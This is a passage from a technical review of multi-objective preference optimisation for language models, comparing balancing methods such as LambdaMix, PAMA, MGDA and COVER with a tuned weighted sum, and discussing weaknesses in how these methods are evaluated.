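Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, return to averaging parameters but train the parts together. Their method, LambdaMix, freezes the original model and adds one small set of trainable parameters, called an adapter, per objective. The requested weights determine both how the adapters are mixed to write answers and how much each reward counts in training them. The adapters therefore learn while mixed, unlike the specialists in Rewarded Soups. Training starts at equal weights and gradually widens the range of weights.

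On Qwen3.5-9B, adjusting the objectives' weights changed LambdaMix's average helpfulness score by up to 1.93 points, compared with 0.30 for a prompt-conditioned model. Across eleven settings, raising an objective's weight lowered that objective's score once with LambdaMix and five times with the prompt-conditioned model. LambdaMix's advantage was smaller on Qwen3-4B, where helpfulness changed by up to 0.79 points, compared with 0.58 for the method from *One Model for All*. On Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes prompts among separately trained adapters had a higher hypervolume than LambdaMix.

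### Someone still has to choose the weights

A steerable model meets one of the four demands for balance, since users can request a trade-off and get it, but it may not meet the other three. MAESTRO protects the worst-served request but not the worst objective. In the three-model example, the user who wants only helpfulness gets a sum of 0.9 from a model that scores 0.3 on brevity. Hypervolume, with Lee and colleagues' reference point, also doesn't show whether an objective's score is lower than it was before training.

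A wide front also does not guarantee a good default setting. Many users will probably never change the weights, so developers must choose a point for them, as they would with a fixed weighted sum. The advantage is that they can choose after seeing the results and change the default without retraining. But equal weights are not a neutral choice, since they gave the Tülu mixture its worst coding score.

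Some objectives can be improved together. In human ratings from HelpSteer, Tsoi and Dönmez found that helpfulness and correctness favoured different answers in under 3% of pairs, and MODPO improved both at every weight they tried. Helpfulness and concision disagreed in 77% of pairs, and which one improved depended on the weight. The disagreement rate did not predict the result on UltraFeedback, where the objectives mostly agreed but every trained model scored lower on the second one. Much of the apparent conflict came from long, repetitive answers, so the right remedy was to block repetition, which raised both scores by 0.10 to 0.15, rather than to change the weights.

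When objectives really conflict, developers may not want to leave the whole choice to users. Multi-objective decoding even allows negative weights. When Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness specialist a weight of 5 and a safety specialist a weight of −4, the harmlessness score fell to −14.9, from −8.3 with the helpfulness specialist alone. A developer who lets users control harmlessness therefore needs to set a minimum weight for it and test the model at that minimum as well as at the default.

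## How the methods compare with a plain weighted sum

Most of the evidence for a balancing method comes from the researchers who designed it. They also decide how carefully to tune the weighted sum they compare it with, and many try only one set of weights. Lu and Jiang come closest to an independent test, because they ran nine existing methods with the same models and rewards. They are not entirely neutral, since they also propose their own method, COVER, and helped develop one of the nine.

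### Nine methods, one setup

Five of the methods combine the rewards into a single score: the weighted sum with equal weights, the smooth Tchebycheff score, PAMA, the dynamic weights of Lu and colleagues, and a Lagrangian method that sets floors, much as MOPO does. The other four come from multi-task learning:

- MGDA takes the shortest weighted average of the gradients.
- GradNorm keeps the weighted gradients at similar lengths, with extra weight for objectives that learn slowly.
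- Nash-MTL looks for the step with the largest product of gains.
- FAMO shifts weight to the objectives whose losses have recently fallen least.

Lu and Jiang's study covers six datasets and nine models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, but they compared all nine methods only on MATH-500 and IFEval, and only with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. On the other four datasets, they compared only the weighted sum and COVER. They trained each of the larger models with at most three methods.

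Lu and Jiang count an objective's drop from its peak as interference if it exceeds both the noise and 15% of the objective's range while another objective improves. They chose 15% because drops never exceeded 11% of the range when training on accuracy alone, but were 23% to 45% in joint training.

On MATH-500, three models were trained with each of the nine methods and with COVER. Interference occurred in 19 of these 30 runs, and in each case the objective that fell was accuracy.

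| Model | Runs with interference | Which methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 8 of 10 | All except PAMA and COVER |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 10 of 10 | All |
| Qwen3-1.7B, base | 1 of 10 | Only the weighted sum |

The choice of model affected the results far more than the choice of method. PAMA's run on the instruction-tuned model counts as interference only because accuracy fell by 0.04, and PAMA barely changed the model otherwise.

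The Qwen3 result is the study's clearest evidence against the weighted sum. Under the weighted sum, accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak as answers shrank to about 210 tokens, while none of the other methods caused interference. But this was a single run, and the problem disappeared when Lu and Jiang switched the reinforcement learning algorithm to GRPO, where the weighted sum ended at an accuracy of 0.62, the same as COVER. The overall pattern stayed the same under GRPO. Interference appeared in 20 or 21 of 30 runs (the paper gives both figures), and all but one of those runs used Qwen2.5 models.

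Single runs are a weak basis for ranking the methods. Lu and Jiang tested on 100 of the 500 problems in MATH-500, so an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of five percentage points. COVER's results also varied between two experiments on the base Qwen2.5 model. In the main comparison, it ended at 0.42 after a drop of 0.04. In the other experiment, it averaged 0.353 over three runs with a drop of 0.157, no better than the weighted sum's 0.359 and 0.141.

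The smooth Tchebycheff and Lagrangian methods had the highest final accuracy on the base Qwen2.5 model, at 0.44. Their answers were three to four times as long as COVER's, so they kept accuracy by giving up conciseness. That may be a better trade-off for many users, but a weighted sum with a larger weight on accuracy might have produced the same trade-off.

MGDA had the largest drop on that model, 0.42 from its peak. The gradient methods didn't help, perhaps partly because there was little conflict between the objectives to resolve. Lu and Jiang found that the cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly positive or close to zero, even though accuracy fell.

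### Why PAMA failed

He and Maghsudi report that PAMA beat a weighted sum on three models. On GPT-2 XL, for example, the weighted sum made answers longer but hardly any funnier, while PAMA improved both length and humour. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, PAMA never learned to solve maths problems on either base model. On IFEval it wrote maximum-length answers, which ruined both conciseness and instruction following.

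The two sets of results may be compatible. All three of He and Maghsudi's experiments rewarded longer answers, whereas Lu and Jiang rewarded shorter ones, so a drift toward long answers would count as success in the first study and failure in the second. PAMA's selectiveness may also matter, because it reinforces only answers that are better than expected on every objective. Before training, the base Qwen2.5 model got 2% of the maths problems right and wrote clear solutions to 3%, so very few of its answers could have qualified. Neither team tested these explanations.

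### What happens when someone tunes the weights

The IFEval results are more reliable because they average three runs. Lu and Jiang also tried other fixed weights for IFEval. The model is the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, and helpfulness again means word count, up to 150. The weights in the last two rows follow the order of the columns.

| Method | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Conciseness | Lowest score |
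|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Dynamic weights | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Lagrangian | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| PAMA | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| MGDA | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| GradNorm | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Nash-MTL | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| FAMO | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
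| Weighted sum, 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Weighted sum, 0.55 / 0.25 / 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The plain weighted sum, with equal weights, ranked second of the nine methods on worst-objective score, just behind dynamic weights. COVER did about as well as these two. Lu and Jiang helped develop both dynamic weights and COVER, the only two methods that matched the plain weighted sum in this comparison.

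MGDA and FAMO have higher average scores than the equally weighted sum because they raised helpfulness to its maximum, though they left instruction following near its starting score of about 0.50. But adjusting the weights worked better than MGDA. With a weight of 0.55 on helpfulness, the weighted sum scored within 0.01 of MGDA on helpfulness and conciseness and 0.07 higher on instruction following.

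There is a better case for the Lagrangian method, which had the best instruction following. But none of the fixed weights that Lu and Jiang tried put much more than a third of the total on that objective. A weighted sum with more weight on it might match the Lagrangian method, but nobody has tested this.

Scores in the conciseness column are relative to the run's own earlier answers, so a model that used to write very long ones can score well while still writing 150 words. This is how some methods score almost 1 on two objectives that seem to be opposites.

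Tuning also includes deciding when to stop training. On MATH-500, the instruction-tuned model's accuracy rose above its starting score within the first 200 steps under nearly every method, then later fell below it. A developer using an ordinary weighted sum might have preserved some of that gain by keeping the checkpoint that scored best on a validation set. Lu and Jiang don't test this, because they compare the methods by their scores at the end of training.

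### The same dispute in multi-task learning

In 2022, researchers in multi-task learning debated whether specialised optimisers outperform a plain weighted sum, mostly in supervised training. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared optimisers such as MGDA and gradient surgery with adding up the losses. None of the optimisers consistently beat the plain sum once it had standard regularisation, such as dropout or early stopping. The same was true in their reinforcement learning experiments. They suspect that the specialised optimisers mainly reduce overfitting, which techniques that need less compute can also do. They also found that several earlier papers had reported scores on validation data, which makes overfitting easier to miss.

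Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different explanation. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. A task's share of the examples acts as its weight, so this is a weighted sum in practice. The resulting models formed a curve of trade-offs between the two languages. Every specialised method they tried, including one that sets the weights at random, landed somewhere on that curve, so none gave a better trade-off. In most runs, the methods hardly changed the weights during training.

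When Romanian replaced Chinese, the training data had only about 610,000 Romanian examples, compared with 41 million for French. A weighted sum with a split of roughly 30 to 70 gave the best test results in both languages at once. The specialised methods chose nearly equal weights and did clearly worse, which is some evidence against the idea that they help by preventing overfitting.

The specialised methods were also slow. Training with MGDA ran at 4.8 steps per second, compared with 11.5 for the weighted sum. Xin and colleagues used the same extra time to train a model four times as deep with a weighted sum, and this improved performance on both languages at every trade-off.

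These experiments are stronger evidence about separate tasks than about several objectives scored on one answer, since each translation has its own language and score. Changing weights could also be more useful in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples. Early weights therefore affect what it can learn from later, and a late correction may fail, as COVER's did on the XSum summaries.

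### Points that a weighted sum cannot reach

One theoretical argument against the weighted sum is that it cannot reach some balanced models, however well someone tunes the weights. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) gives the standard version, which is that a weighted sum finds only the convex part of a Pareto front. On a graph with one objective on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Training pushes this line outward until it touches the last achievable point. If the front has a dent, that last point is on one side of the dent or the other, never inside it. In the earlier example of three models scoring (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), the middle one is in a dent.

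Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, asked whether this happens in real networks. They studied a simple linear network in which all tasks share the same inputs and a small number of hidden units. If there are at least as many hidden units as tasks, every task can reach its best loss at the same time. The front is then a single point, which a weighted sum reaches with any positive weights. With fewer units, the tasks compete, and the front can consist of several curved surfaces that meet in a valley, where the balanced solutions lie and a weighted sum can't reach them.

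In one experiment, a network with a single shared unit predicted the forces on three joints of a robot arm. Training it on a weighted sum of the three tasks' losses, with 100,000 different sets of weights, produced solutions clustered around those that were good at only one or two of the tasks. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) found a balanced solution. This is an advantage over the weighted sum, but the network was tiny, and users can't choose which balanced solution MGDA finds.

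Hu and colleagues also describe a way around the problem, which is to keep two networks and choose between them at random for each input. Using the first and third models from the example half the time each gives an average score of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the (0.4, 0.4) in the dent.

A language model already mixes answers, because it samples them. Its average reward on a prompt is $\sum_y p(y)\, r_m(y)$, which is linear in the probabilities $p(y)$. If the model could learn any probabilities, the front of average rewards would have no dents, and a weighted sum could in principle reach every point on it. Real models have limited parameters and training is imperfect, so this is only an approximation. Lu and Jiang note that a 2023 formal analysis of the question needs strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability.

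The numerical problem is easy to see. Suppose a model has two possible answers with rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the reference model gives each half the time. With weight $w$ on the first objective and a KL coefficient of $\beta$, the best model gives the first answer with odds of

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{(2w-1)/\beta}.$$

The model gives the first answer 60% of the time when $\beta$ is 0.1 and $w$ is 0.52. If $\beta$ is 0.001, the value in most of Lu and Jiang's runs, $w$ has to be 0.5002 to get the same result, and at 0.51 the model gives the first answer practically every time. The balanced point is therefore reachable in theory, but nobody could find it by adjusting the weights. A floor on each objective would be much easier to use here, since it sets the desired result directly.

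The dents also matter when every answer has to be balanced, because each answer from the 50/50 mixture still fails on one objective. No weighted sum ranks the (0.4, 0.4) answer above both others, but the per-answer minimum described earlier does.

The argument mostly doesn't matter for separate tasks, at least with large models, which could in principle do well on every task, as Hu and colleagues' wide network does. A small model that lacks the capacity for all its tasks could still have to trade performance on some for performance on others.

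### Weak points in the evidence

The most common weakness in these comparisons is that the weighted sum is not tuned. He and Maghsudi compared PAMA with a weighted sum at fixed weights. That sum improved length but did not improve humour, so they should also have tested one that gave humour more weight. MGDA-Decoupled had a small lead over a sum with equal weights, which are rarely the best ones.

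The learning rate also affects the comparison. Xin and colleagues simulated a search over only three learning rates, each ten times the last. The choice of those three changed the best result six to seven times as much as rerunning the training with a different random seed. Repeating a run five times therefore doesn't show that a new method is better if its rival had a poor learning rate. The ranking of the methods also depended on how much French counted in the final score. MGDA scored higher than gradient surgery when French made up 90% of the score, and lower when the two languages counted equally.

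Tuning a weighted sum takes a lot of compute. With three objectives and weights in steps of 0.1, 36 combinations give every objective some weight, and with four objectives, 84 do. Lee and colleagues measured 9.3 GPU hours per model for a 7-billion-parameter model with two objectives. At that rate, 36 runs would take about 335 GPU hours. A specialised method that reliably found a good balance in one run would be useful even if it never beat the best weighted sum. Few papers test whether their method can do this, and the collapses on IFEval suggest that several of the methods aren't reliable enough.

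The way researchers score the answers is another problem. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) has a typical setup, with two datasets, three reward models for each, and a weighted sum with fixed weights as one of the baselines. Many studies, including He and Maghsudi's, measure success with the same rewards they used in training, so a method can look good because it exploits a reward model's mistakes. Lee and colleagues found such a mistake in their harmlessness reward model.

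Other studies use an AI judge. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a model's attention heads while it is running to strengthen values such as honesty. The study tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and used Qwen3-30B to judge the answers, although two of the tested models were also from the Qwen3 family. AI judges can be fairly accurate. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) checked its judge against people on 1,920 answers and found 98.4% agreement on safety and 84.8% on whether a refusal offered a useful alternative. When the judge and people disagree on about one answer in seven, a lead of less than a point is very weak evidence that one method is better.

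Janiak and colleagues also show that the algorithm used with a weighted sum matters, because the algorithm alone can change the balance between objectives. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with four standard methods that have no special balancing rule. DPO and KTO, a variant that learns from single answers marked good or bad, gave the most factual answers. PPO and DPO gave the safest ones, and PPO best combined brevity with helpful refusals. MODPO's comparison with weighted RLHF, for example, changed both the algorithm and the way of combining the objectives, so it is hard to tell what caused any difference.

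Paunova (2025) is more optimistic. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models*, a December 2025 survey of 47 methods, concludes that multi-objective methods "consistently outperform" single-objective ones when objectives really conflict. That is plausible, but it mostly doesn't address how these methods compare with a weighted sum, which is itself a multi-objective method. Paunova also writes that methods such as Rewarded Soups beat weighted sums when objectives conflict. In Rame and colleagues' own summarisation experiments with Rewarded Soups, though, neither approach was consistently better.

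The survey has no experiments and doesn't pool results from other papers. Its main table compares 14 methods by features such as cost and type of feedback, but several of the methods, including DPO and KTO, have a single objective. The only performance gain in the table, 32.6 points on IFEval, is for Paunova's own method. The survey is a useful guide to existing methods, but it adds little evidence about how well they work.

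No independent comparison of these methods on a larger or publicly used model seems to have appeared by late 2026. Lu and Jiang cite Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 as an example of training with fixed weights, so commercial models do use weighted sums. It is unknown whether a specialised method would have produced better results in those models. Lu and Jiang's results give little basis for a guess, because two models of almost the same size, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, responded very differently to the same training.
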